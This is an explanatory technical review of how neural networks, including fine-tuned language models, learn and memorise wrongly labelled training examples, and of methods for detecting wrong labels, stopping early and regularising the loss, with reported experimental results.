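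Memorisation of individual wrong labels starts somewhat earlier under pair-flip noise, but it reaches the halfway point at nearly the same time at every rate. The network therefore still learns correct labels first, and the early phase remains useful. By the last epoch, test accuracy was on average 18.2 percentage points below its peak on MNIST and 20.1 points below on Fashion-MNIST. Stopping according to accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples with equally noisy labels lost only 0.7 and 2.0 points. All of these results come from one small network design.

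### Look-alikes with the same wrong label

Most images in one subgroup of a class can be mislabelled even when most images in the class are labelled correctly. Suppose that a tenth of the airplane photographs show a plane above the sea, and that annotators label 70% of these "ship". Only 7% of all airplane photographs are then mislabelled, but most of those taken above the sea carry the label "ship". Because these images share the sea as a feature, together they push the network to connect the sea with ships. Researchers call label noise subclass-dominant when mislabelled examples outnumber correctly labelled ones in at least one subgroup of a class.

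Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, studied the mislabelled examples that networks learn early. They corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels in a way that depended on the image, which gave 20,000 mislabelled and 30,000 correctly labelled examples. They defined an example's learning time as the first epoch in which the network predicts the observed label for the second epoch in a row. They sorted the mislabelled examples by learning time into five groups of 4,000 and trained a new network on each group combined with all the correct examples. Every training set had about 12% wrong labels, but the network trained with the earliest-learned group had the lowest test accuracy.

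They also used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example raises (positive score) or lowers (negative score) the loss on clean held-out images. The 4,000 mislabelled examples that the network learned first had a mean score of 4.96, compared with 3.01 for the 4,000 it learned last. The 4,000 correct examples learned first scored −2.22. The early mislabelled group may do more harm because it teaches the network a pattern, such as "sea means ship", that it then applies to new photographs. One of the examples was an airplane against a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". Another, from CIFAR-100, was a mostly orange picture labelled "orange".

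To test whether such images resemble the wrong class, Yuan and colleagues measured distances in the network's internal representation early in training, this time with 20% noise. For each mislabelled example, they divided the distance to the centre of the wrong class by the distance to the centre of the true class. The median ratio was 0.830 for the early-learned examples and 3.923 for the rest. About 53.8% of the early-learned examples lay closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the others. This evidence is partly circular, because the network already predicted the wrong label for the early-learned examples and would be expected to place them near that class.

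In a further experiment that avoids the problem, Yuan and colleagues first trained a network on the 30,000 correct examples alone, then continued training it with each group of mislabelled ones. The network still learned the earliest group much faster than the later ones, although its representation had formed without any wrong labels.

If a network can already classify the images, the wrong labels supply most of the gradient from the first step. How soon the network fits each wrong label depends on how well the image's features support that label. The same experiment is also relevant to the premise that the network starts with random predictions, so that every example contributes about equally to the gradient.

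They compared how consistently correct labels are learned before wrong ones under three types of noise. Starting from CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, they repeatedly kept the examples with the shortest learning times until 60% of the training set remained. If every correct label had been learned before every wrong one, none of the remaining labels would have been wrong, while a random selection would have left 40% wrong. The actual share was 4.57% under uniform noise, 10.19% under pair-flip noise and 12.52% under input-dependent noise. Correct labels were mostly learned first in all three cases, but exceptions were more than twice as common under pair-flip and input-dependent noise, where the wrong labels follow a pattern, as under uniform noise.

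Yuan and colleagues tested only images, and they describe their account of the harm as observational, with no formal theory. Human labelling errors also tend to be learned after correct labels, with exceptions. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports the loss on CIFAR-10N-Worst for a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After two epochs, the wrong labels could be distinguished from the correct ones by their higher loss. After forty, the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, and the losses of the two groups overlapped.

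### Correct labels that the network learns late

The gradient argument also depends on correct examples sharing features with the rest of their class, so that the network fits them quickly and their residuals shrink. An unusual but correctly labelled photograph shares few of those features, so its residual stays large and it behaves much like a mislabelled example early in training.

Pan and colleagues found such images in CIFAR-10N-Worst. They averaged each example's loss over the first 30 epochs and counted examples with an average above 1.2 as hard to learn. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.30 on the observed label. The examples above this threshold included correctly labelled dogs as well as cats labelled "dog".

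The share of hard examples depends on the dataset. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages each example's margin over training, where the margin is the score of the observed label minus the highest score of any other class. A negative average means that, on average, another class scored higher than the observed label. On CIFAR-10, most examples with negative averages were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples also had negative averages. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many photographs per class and many classes that resemble each other, so the other photographs in a class do less to help the network learn each one's label.

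Hard, correctly labelled examples differ from mislabelled ones over a longer period of training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions for easy correct images match their labels almost throughout training, those for hard correct images match only some of the time, and those for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the label. *Late Stopping* (2023) uses this difference by training for longer and counting the epochs before the network first predicts an example's observed label consistently. Methods that keep only what the network learns early tend to discard hard correct examples, including rare subtypes that a network can get right only by memorising them.

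### Modular addition

In some tasks, such as modular addition, every example is hard in this sense. Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so with the modulus P = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* uses this task because it has an exact rule, which the networks eventually represent internally.

The researchers took all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and trained on a random half. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they replaced the sum with one of the 112 wrong answers at random. The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. The input represented each number as a list of 113 entries with a single 1, so it didn't indicate that 5 and 6 are neighbours. Each update used the whole training set, so one epoch was one update, and most runs lasted 200,000 epochs.

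The networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose first with Adam, AdamW (a variant that also shrinks the weights at every step), Muon (a newer optimiser) and plain gradient descent, which was far slower. This happened both in networks too small to fit every label and in networks large enough to do so. The difference in speed between fitting wrong and correct labels was not drastic, and it was largest when few labels were wrong.

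The researchers explain this by splitting the gradient into a sum over the correct labels, g_c, and a sum over the wrong ones, g_w. For a small step, the average fall in the loss of a mislabelled example is proportional to

s_w = g_w · (g_c + g_w) / N_w,

where N_w is the number of mislabelled examples. The corresponding rate for correct examples, s_c, has g_c in place of the first g_w and their number N_c below. At the start of training, the researchers found that g_c and g_w partly opposed each other but that both rates were positive, with s_w the larger. They attribute the difference to the small number of wrong labels, which lets each one receive a stronger push. Training on the whole set repeats that push at every step. With small batches, each step contains different wrong labels, and a push that helps to fit one set of them does little for the next.

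The small number of mislabelled examples cannot fully explain why they are learned early. Expanding s_w gives |g_w|²/N_w + (g_c · g_w)/N_w. The second term is negative, and because N_w is small, the conflict between the gradients slows the learning of each mislabelled example more than that of each correct one. Wrong labels can be learned first only if |g_w|²/N_w exceeds |g_c|²/N_c by enough to make up for this. The ratio |g|²/N grows with the size of the group when the gradients in the group point in similar directions, which gives correct labels a large advantage on photographs. When the gradients are unrelated, the ratio is the average squared length of one gradient. Wrong labels can therefore be learned first only when the correct ones hardly reinforce each other.

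Modular addition meets that condition. The pair (3, 5) has the sum 8, and any other pair with that sum differs from it in both numbers. If (3, 5) is wrongly labelled 20, the pairs (3, 17) and (15, 5) each share a number with it and have 20 as their correct sum. On average, one of these two pairs is in the training half. An update that raises the score of 20 for that pair also raises it slightly for (3, 5), and no correctly labelled pair that shares a number with (3, 5) does the same for 8. This argument rests on the structure of the task, not on a measurement of the cause, but it fits the wider gap at low noise, when more of these related pairs carry their correct sums.

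The researchers looked for the same reversal on MNIST by training a three-layer network on the whole set at every step. The table shows the first two updates.

| Wrong labels | Update | Wrong labels predicted | Correct labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

Chance is enough to explain the result after the first update, which they read as a brief lead for the wrong labels. A network that classifies 2.86% of the images correctly gives a wrong class to the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, about 10.8% of the predictions will match them by chance, which is almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 6.0% and 5.8% for the second update. The MNIST network had not learned anything useful after one step, and there is no sign that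 it had memorised wrong labels. In modular addition, a random guess matches a given wrong label less than 1% of the time, so chance cannot explain the lead there.

### Ordinary addition

A language model trained on ordinary addition learned in the opposite order, picking up the correct answers before the wrong ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong totals. They scored the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and it began to switch to the wrong digits only after step 5,000.

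The noise rate probably doesn't explain the difference, because in modular addition the wrong labels' lead over the correct ones grew when there were fewer wrong labels. Batch size may contribute, since Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sums. But the MNIST network also trained on its whole set at every step, and its correct labels were far ahead by the second update.

The more likely cause is that the examples have features in common. Both numbers in each sum start with a digit from 1 to 4, so there are only 16 combinations of leading digits, each with about 2,500 training sums. Du and colleagues note that memorising these combinations alone would give the right first digit about half the time. The model can therefore make progress using features that thousands of correct examples share, whereas the network for modular addition has to construct such features first. The two experiments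 also differ in network design, and neither varied these factors one at a time. Du and colleagues caution that learning the general rule does not always come before memorisation.

### When correct labels come first

A network can be expected to fit most correct labels before most wrong ones when two conditions hold. First, the true label must be clearly more common than any other single label among similar training examples, not just in the class as a whole. Second, examples with the same true label must share features that the network can use from the first training steps. The evidence is strongest for image classifiers trained in small batches from random weights.

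Even then, the learning order describes groups of examples, so the time taken to learn one example does not show whether its label is correct.

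## What training curves reveal about which labels are wrong

Early in training, a network usually fits correct labels, while its predictions differ from wrong ones. M and R measure this gap exactly, but computing them requires the true labels. Outside controlled experiments, people have only the observed labels and the network's predictions, but the gap also appears in several quantities computed from these.

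Suppose the network gives the earlier photograph of a deer a probability of 0.90 for "deer" and 0.05 for "cat", and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over eight other classes. The table compares a correct label with a wrong one.

| Measure | Definition | Observed label "deer" | Observed label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Minus the logarithm of the observed label's probability | 0.11 | 3.00 |
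| Residual length | Square root of the summed squares of p − y | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Margin | Observed label's score minus the highest other score | 2.89 | −2.89 |
| Agreement | Whether the predicted class is the observed label | Yes | No |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the prediction, −Σ p ln p | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Loss, residual length, margin and agreement depend on the observed label, but entropy does not, so it is the same in both columns. Entropy can separate correct from wrong labels only indirectly, if the conflict between a wrong label and the image's features keeps the network uncertain.

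People use the gap in three ways. Early stopping ends training before M rises. Small-loss selection trains the network only on examples whose observed labels have a low loss. Steering the loss keeps every example but changes how strongly each one affects the weight updates. Some methods also detect wrong labels with a network that receives privileged information.

### How well the signals separate right from wrong

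Researchers often evaluate these scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUROC requires knowing which labels are wrong, so the figures come from data with known errors.

Baygorrea and Gomes computed it for their MNIST networks under uniform noise, averaging each score over the first 10 or the first 50 epochs.

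| Score | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 10 epochs | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| Loss, 50 epochs | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.722 |
| Entropy, 10 epochs | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| Entropy, 50 epochs | 0.831 | 0.730 | 0.656 | 0.571 |
| How often the predicted class changed, 50 epochs | 0.928 | 0.876 | 0.806 | 0.659 |

The loss identifies wrong labels almost perfectly over the first ten epochs, before much memorisation has happened. It is less reliable over fifty, because the network has by then fitted many wrong labels and their loss has dropped. Changes in the predicted class are a weak signal over the first ten epochs (0.55 to 0.57) and a stronger one over fifty, probably because the prediction has to switch away from the true class when the network memorises a wrong label.

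MNIST is an easy case. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, compared detection scores on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, early in training and somewhat later. LiLAW weights the loss of each example, and one of its weights also works as a detector. That weight is the sigmoid (which maps any number to between 0 and 1) of α times the observed label's probability, minus the largest probability, where α is learned in training. It is high when the network agrees confidently with the observed label.

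| Score | AUROC at epoch 3 | AUROC at epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LiLAW's weight for easy examples | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Margin averaged over training | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Residual length | 0.918 | 0.757 |
| Gradient length | 0.640 | 0.703 |
| Forgetting | 0.500 | 0.578 |

Forgetting is the number of times a network stops predicting an observed label it had predicted before, and three epochs are too few for that to happen often. Three other established scores did worse than the margin at both epochs. The residual length deteriorates quickly, as the loss does on MNIST, while the averaged margin barely changes.

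Moturu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged examples that really are mislabelled and recall is the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. For the residual length at epoch 3, this area is only 0.316. When half the labels are wrong, a completely reversed ranking has an area of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, so 0.316 is inconsistent with an AUROC of 0.918 unless the two calculations used the score in opposite directions. The AUROC figures are safer to compare.

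### Stopping early

To stop before memorisation, one needs a sign of it that does not depend on true labels. In 2022, Forouzesh and colleagues proposed a measure they call susceptibility. Their starting point was their finding that a network trained on clean labels resists a new wrong label for much longer than one trained on noisy labels. Susceptibility turns this into something cheap enough to compute throughout training:

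1. Take a small batch of unlabelled inputs and give them random labels.
2. Measure the loss on this batch.
3. Make one training step on the batch, using a copy of the network, and measure the loss again.
4. Average the drop in loss over all the epochs so far.

A large drop means that the network easily fits labels unrelated to the inputs. Across many convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.884 with accuracy on the mislabelled training examples. Forouzesh and colleagues kept only the networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These averaged 76.15% accuracy on the test set, against 77.93% for networks chosen using the true labels. Susceptibility describes the whole network, so it does not show which labels are wrong.

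Later signals do not use the random labels. Label Wave (2024) tracks the share of training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next. This share falls while the network learns the common patterns and rises again when it begins to memorise, so the rule is to stop training at the first minimum. Baygorrea and Gomes tested it alongside their own candidate, statistical complexity, which is the entropy of a prediction multiplied by its distance from a uniform guess. It is highest for predictions that are neither certain nor completely undecided.

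The more familiar approach is to stop when accuracy on held-out examples peaks. The held-out labels normally contain the same errors as the training labels, but under uniform noise this matters less than one might expect. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the network's true accuracy is A, then with C classes

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)A + ρ(1 − A)/(C − 1).

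With ten classes and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.089 + 0.111A. A network with a true accuracy of 86% appears to score 18.4%, and one with 20% appears to score 11.1%. These scores rank the networks correctly, but the differences are a ninth as large, so chance variation in a small held-out set can hide them. With 500 examples, the standard error near the peak is about 1.7 points, which corresponds to about 16 points of true accuracy.

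The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost on MNIST, compared with stopping at the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 5,000 noisy held-out examples | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best accuracy on 500 noisy held-out examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
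| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Peak of statistical complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off is nearly as bad as not stopping, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises. Noisy held-out labels work well, and the size of the held-out set matters mainly at 80% noise, consistent with the formula. Label Wave does about as well without held-out data, although Baygorrea and Gomes used true labels to pick this version from several. Statistical complexity fails at 60% noise and above, where it peaks midway through memorisation.

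Noisy held-out labels are less trustworthy when the errors depend on the input. If annotators regularly label planes above the sea "ship", the held-out set contains the same mistake, and measured accuracy rises as the network learns to make it. Stopping early can also be the wrong choice, since the larger convolutional networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained reached their best test performance after fitting every random label.

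### Selecting small-loss examples

A network that picks its own training examples by their low loss can reinforce its mistakes. If it has wrongly learned to call some cats dogs, those cats have a low loss when labelled "dog", so it keeps training on them. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, therefore trains two networks, each on the examples that have a small loss for the other. Someone has to choose how many examples to keep at each step, which Pan and colleagues note is difficult in practice. A more flexible option is to fit a mixture of two distributions to the losses, one for low values and one for high values, and use the fit to set the dividing line.

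In results that Liu and colleagues collected, a later version of co-teaching reached 85.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform label noise, against 79.4% for ordinary training. Each figure is the highest from any epoch, and finding that epoch in practice would require clean labels. The gain is smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs labelled from the surrounding text, where an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. The original co-teaching method reached 70.15% on it and ordinary training 69.21%, according to figures that Moturu and colleagues took from earlier papers.

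Liu and colleagues give two reasons why selecting low-loss examples may work less well than hoped. The network already predicts these examples well, so their residuals are small and the network learns slowly from them. The selected subset may also lack the variety needed to generalise.

The filter also leaves out hard but correctly labelled examples. Pan and colleagues note that a strict threshold discards many correct labels, while a lenient one admits many wrong ones. Their method, Confidence Tracking, uses changes in the model's predictions instead of the size of the loss. In CIFAR-10N-Worst, the probability of "dog" for hard but correctly labelled dogs rose faster than that of any other class, even while it was still low. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog". The method therefore measures the gap between the observed label's probability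 and that of each other class, and accepts the label if a statistical test finds that every gap is rising. The difference on mislabelled cats was small, so the test needs many epochs of predictions, and its reasoning holds only in the early-learning phase. Adding Confidence Tracking to existing selection methods improved their accuracy.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* addresses the same confusion by combining entropy with agreement between the prediction and the label. Entropy alone fails because a hard, correctly labelled image of a mole and a mislabelled one can have nearly identical entropy curves. The proposed score, the signed entropy integral, sums the entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the network predicts the observed label and negative when it does not. In the table at the start, the deer would contribute +0.50 with the label "deer" and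 −0.50 with the label "cat". A hard, correctly labelled example typically contributes negative values at first and positive ones later, which partly cancel, while a mislabelled example's values stay negative until the network memorises its label.

The method sets its cut-off by moving a small random sample of images into an invented extra class. These images are certainly mislabelled, so their average score becomes the threshold, and the method flags everything below it. The tests used medical images, with wrong labels placed mostly in classes that a reference network tends to confuse. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong labels in ISIC (skin photographs) and PANDA (prostate tissue images).

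| Score | ISIC, 10% wrong | ISIC, 40% wrong | PANDA, 10% wrong | PANDA, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy summed over epochs | 35.3 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 67.3 |
| Signed entropy, last epoch only | 35.7 | 57.9 | 41.7 | 62.9 |
| Signed entropy summed over epochs | 47.8 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 |

The method needs both the sign and the summing. On CIFAR-100N, where human annotators made the errors, it reached 81.4, compared with 74.5 for the averaged margin. But its F1 of 47.8 on ISIC at 10% noise is modest. If it had found every wrong label there, only 31% of the images it flagged would have been mislabelled, and a filter would have discarded the rest despite their correct labels.

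### When removing suspects does not help

A study of tabular data shows how much such losses matter. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, worked with 870,514 apps from Google's app store. The task is to predict which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. The labels record only whether an app had disappeared by a later check, so an app its developer withdrew voluntarily gets the same label as one Google banned.

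Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three detectors to find suspicious labels before training the final model, an ensemble of decision trees. They did not use neural networks or training curves. The first detector flags apps whose features are unusual for their label. The second flags apps whose nearest neighbours mostly have the opposite label. The third flags apps whose label disagrees with the prediction of a simple classifier trained on other apps. They deleted the flagged apps from the 609,359 training examples and retrained the model. AUROC here is the probability that the model ranks a random removed app above a random surviving one.

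| Apps deleted from the training set | Number deleted | AUROC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Classifier disagrees | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

No deletion improved the model. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give two reasons. The apps that all three detectors flagged make up less than 1% of the data, so even perfect detection could hardly change a score computed over 261,155 test apps. The larger groups include difficult cases that the model needs to place the boundary between the classes, so deleting them hurts the model more than the cleaner labels help. They also note that the test labels come from the same process and contain the same errors, so a model that had learned the right answer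 would be marked wrong where the test label is wrong. They ran no significance tests, and the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Some of the flagged labels probably are wrong. A model trained only on apps flagged by all three detectors scored 0.25 on the test set, far below chance, which the study treats as its strongest evidence. The low score is partly a result of how the apps were chosen, because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict the general pattern. Two outside malware scanners provide a better check. Among the removed apps that both scanners rated as malicious at the strictest threshold, those flagged by all three detectors appeared only 0.43 times as often as expected. This is consistent with many of the flagged apps being harmless ones that their developers had withdrawn.

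### Steering the loss

Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discards no examples. For each training example, the method keeps a target t, a running average of the network's predictions that it updates with the rule t ← βt + (1 − β)p, where β is between 0 and 1. Since predictions early in training usually favour the true label, so does the target. The loss is

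cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩),

where the sum runs over the n examples, λ sets the strength of the extra term, and ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over classes of p times t. The closer the prediction is to a confident target, the closer ⟨p, t⟩ is to 1 and the lower the logarithm falls. Minimising the loss therefore pulls predictions towards their targets.

The effect is easiest to follow in the gradient, where the new loss replaces the residual p − y with p − y + λg. Because the probabilities add up to one, the entry of g for class c simplifies to

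g_c = p_c (⟨p, t⟩ − t_c) / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

Suppose there are three classes, and the prediction and target for the deer photograph are both 0.90 for "deer", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". Then ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.815. The target for "deer" is above this value, so g is negative for "deer" (−0.41). It is positive for the other two classes (0.21 each). The table uses λ = 2. Gradient descent moves against these numbers, so a negative entry raises a class's score and a positive one lowers it.

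| Class | Extra term, 2g | Residual, label "deer" | With extra term | Residual, label "cat" | With extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | −0.83 | −0.10 | −0.93 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Cat | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.95 | −0.54 |
| Dog | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

With the wrong label, the extra term cuts the push against "deer" from 0.90 to 0.07 and the push towards "cat" by a little under half. If the network still drifts to 0.80 for "deer" and 0.15 for "cat" before the target has changed, the extra term grows. The push towards "cat" then shrinks to 0.09, and the entry for "deer" becomes −0.21, which raises its score again. With the correct label, the extra term raises the pull towards "deer" from 0.10 to 0.93, so correctly labelled examples keep their influence after the network has fitted them.

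The logarithm keeps the extra term from fading as the network grows confident, which is when the pull of the wrong label is strongest. Differentiating it introduces a division by 1 − ⟨p, t⟩, so the "deer" entry of g approaches −0.5 when prediction and target are equal and nearly certain. Liu and colleagues also tried the more obvious penalty on the divergence between predictions and targets, but it made the network overfit the targets.

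With a ResNet-34 and 40% uniform noise, the method raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. When the wrong labels on CIFAR-100 depended on the class, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 73.3%. On Clothing1M, where the label errors occur naturally, it rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. This gain was several times that from co-teaching but much smaller than the gains with artificial noise. A version with two networks, averaged weights and blended training images reached 74.8% on Clothing1M.

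The method depends on accurate targets. If the network learns a mislabelled example early, the target soon favours the wrong class, and the extra term then makes the wrong label harder to correct.

LiLAW multiplies each example's loss by the sum of three weights, for easy, moderate and hard examples. After every training step, it adjusts the three parameters behind these weights using a batch of held-out examples whose labels may also be wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, this raised the accuracy of a pretrained network from 75.2% to 76.6%, and a clean held-out set did no better. With 20% noise in the training labels, the gain was 0.67 points when the held-out labels were all correct and 0.59 when 90% of them were wrong. With a hundred classes and 90% uniform noise, the true label is still about eleven times as common as any single wrong one, which makes this robustness less surprising.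 Held-out errors that favour one wrong class would be a harder test.

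## Whether memorising wrong labels damages what the network has learned

Early stopping, small-loss selection and loss steering all aim to keep a network from fitting wrong labels. An extra input that exists only during training can instead let the network fit them without relying on the ordinary input, such as a photograph or sentence. The case for such inputs therefore depends on whether fitting a wrong label through the ordinary input damages what the network has learned from it.

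Memorising wrong labels could damage a network in three ways. Its outputs could get worse, so that it misclassifies more new examples. Its internal features could get worse, so that the hidden layers no longer separate the true classes as well. Or memorisation could use up capacity (units and weights) that the network needs for the general rule. The remedy depends on which of these happens. If only the outputs get worse, refitting the output layer would be enough. Damage to the features would have to be prevented during training, and a larger network might make up for lost capacity.

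### Worse outputs

Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks lost test accuracy as they memorised uniform label noise. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, accuracy at the last epoch was 38 to 40 points below its peak under each of four training procedures. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was 36 points. The main exception is Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger convolutional networks, which performed best after fitting every random label.

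Wrong labels also harm pretrained language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on a specific task, after corrupting part of the training data. For sentiment classification, they swapped "positive" and "negative" on some reviews. For question answering, they replaced some answers with answers to other questions. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and, for question answering, F1 based on the words shared with the correct answer. All test data were clean.

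| Task | Model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Question answering | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

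Qwen2 classified 70.0% of the reviews correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with 40% wrong labels made it worse. Typing and grammatical errors in the input text mostly changed the scores by no more than about two points, and sometimes improved them. The overall trend is clear, although individual figures fluctuate. Llama-2 did better on sentiment with 30% wrong labels than with none, and better on question answering with 40% than with 30%.

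### When accuracy is a poor guide to features

A network can have very low accuracy and still recognise the classes. For example, Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on MNIST with every label wrong, and its test accuracy was 0.5%. It had to recognise the digits to avoid the right answers so consistently.

They also measured how much the test predictions reduced the uncertainty about the true digit. The reduction was 4.0% of the maximum, compared with 0.2% for a network trained on labels drawn at random from all ten classes. A wrong label rules out only one class, which removes 1 − ln 9/ln 10, or 4.6%, of the uncertainty, so one prediction gave almost as much information about the true digit as one wrong label. The same experiment on Fashion-MNIST gave a test accuracy of 1.6%.

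This result shows that we cannot tell what has happened inside a network from a fall in accuracy alone. It is not evidence that features survive the memorisation of meaningless labels, because labels that are always wrong contain a learnable pattern.

### A rule beneath the memorised answers

The modular-addition networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* allow a more direct check, because the form of the rule is known. When hidden units square their input, an exact solution exists in which each neuron's weights follow cosine waves of a single frequency ω. Up to a constant factor, the weight is cos(θa + α) for the first number a, cos(θb + β) for the second number b, and cos(θc + α + β) for the answer c, where θ = 2πω/113.

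Such a neuron adds the first two weights and squares the sum, which produces the product 2 cos(θa + α) cos(θb + β). This equals

cos(θ(a + b) + α + β) + cos(θ(a − b) + α − β).

Multiplying the first term by the answer weight gives ½ cos(θ(a + b − c)) plus a term that depends on α and β. The neuron's other contributions also depend on α and β, and all of these terms cancel out over many neurons with different values of α and β. The remaining term is largest when c = a + b (mod 113), and combining several frequencies makes this peak sharper.

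The networks in the experiment used ReLU units, for which nobody has an exact solution, but their weights also became periodic. The researchers guessed that each neuron's strongest wave carried the rule and that the other waves stored the wrong labels. They tested this by frequency filtering, which needs no further training:

1. Take one hidden neuron. Its weights form three lists of 113 numbers, one for the possible first numbers, one for the second numbers and one for the answers.
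2. Use a Fourier transform to write the list for the answers as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and find the strongest wave.
3. Keep only that wave in the list for the answers. In the other two lists, keep only the wave of the same frequency.
4. Repeat this for every neuron, leave the output biases as they were, and test the resulting network on new pairs.
5. Build a second network from everything the filter removed, and test that as well.

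After training with 80% wrong labels, the unfiltered network did badly on new pairs, while the filtered one was almost perfect. The network built from the removed waves still fitted many of the wrong labels but hardly generalised.

The filter forces every neuron into the right form. It also raised the test accuracy of networks trained on clean labels, so part of its benefit comes from something other than removing memorised answers. But it does not supply the whole rule, because it does not set the phases α and β or the phase of the answer weights. In the trained networks, the answer phase was close to the sum of the other two, as the exact solution requires, and this relation must have come from training. It became less exact as the share of wrong labels rose, so the noise somewhat damaged the internal rule, but not enough to stop it from working.

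A simpler version, which kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a Transformer's output layer, reduced accuracy on the wrong training labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on the correct training labels fell only from 100% to 98.1%.

Frequency filtering is useful as evidence but not as a general way to repair networks. It works because the researchers knew what form the rule would take, and nobody knows the form of the rule for recognising deer.

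### How a language model stores exceptions to addition

Du and colleagues looked for a surviving rule without assuming its form. Their small Transformer was trained on four-digit sums, 5% of them with wrong totals. Each wrong total differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could not get any part of it by adding.

The model began memorising the wrong labels after step 5,000. Until then, its accuracy on the mislabelled sums, scored against the corrected answers, closely matched its accuracy on unseen sums. When training ended at step 12,000, it reproduced the wrong labels for nearly all the mislabelled sums but answered nearly all the correctly labelled and unseen sums correctly, so memorisation had hardly affected its outputs on new data.

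When the model was given a mislabelled sum it had memorised, it still did the addition and replaced the result with the memorised answer late in its computation. Du and colleagues showed this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state after each layer. At layer 2, the state of a mislabelled sum gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised wrong one about 10% of the time. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A larger model with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained from scratch on the same task, also went from the correct answer to the memorised one.

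The model could also still complete the correct answer to a memorised sum. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, it produced the remaining digits almost perfectly, although its training data had contained only the wrong total for that sum.

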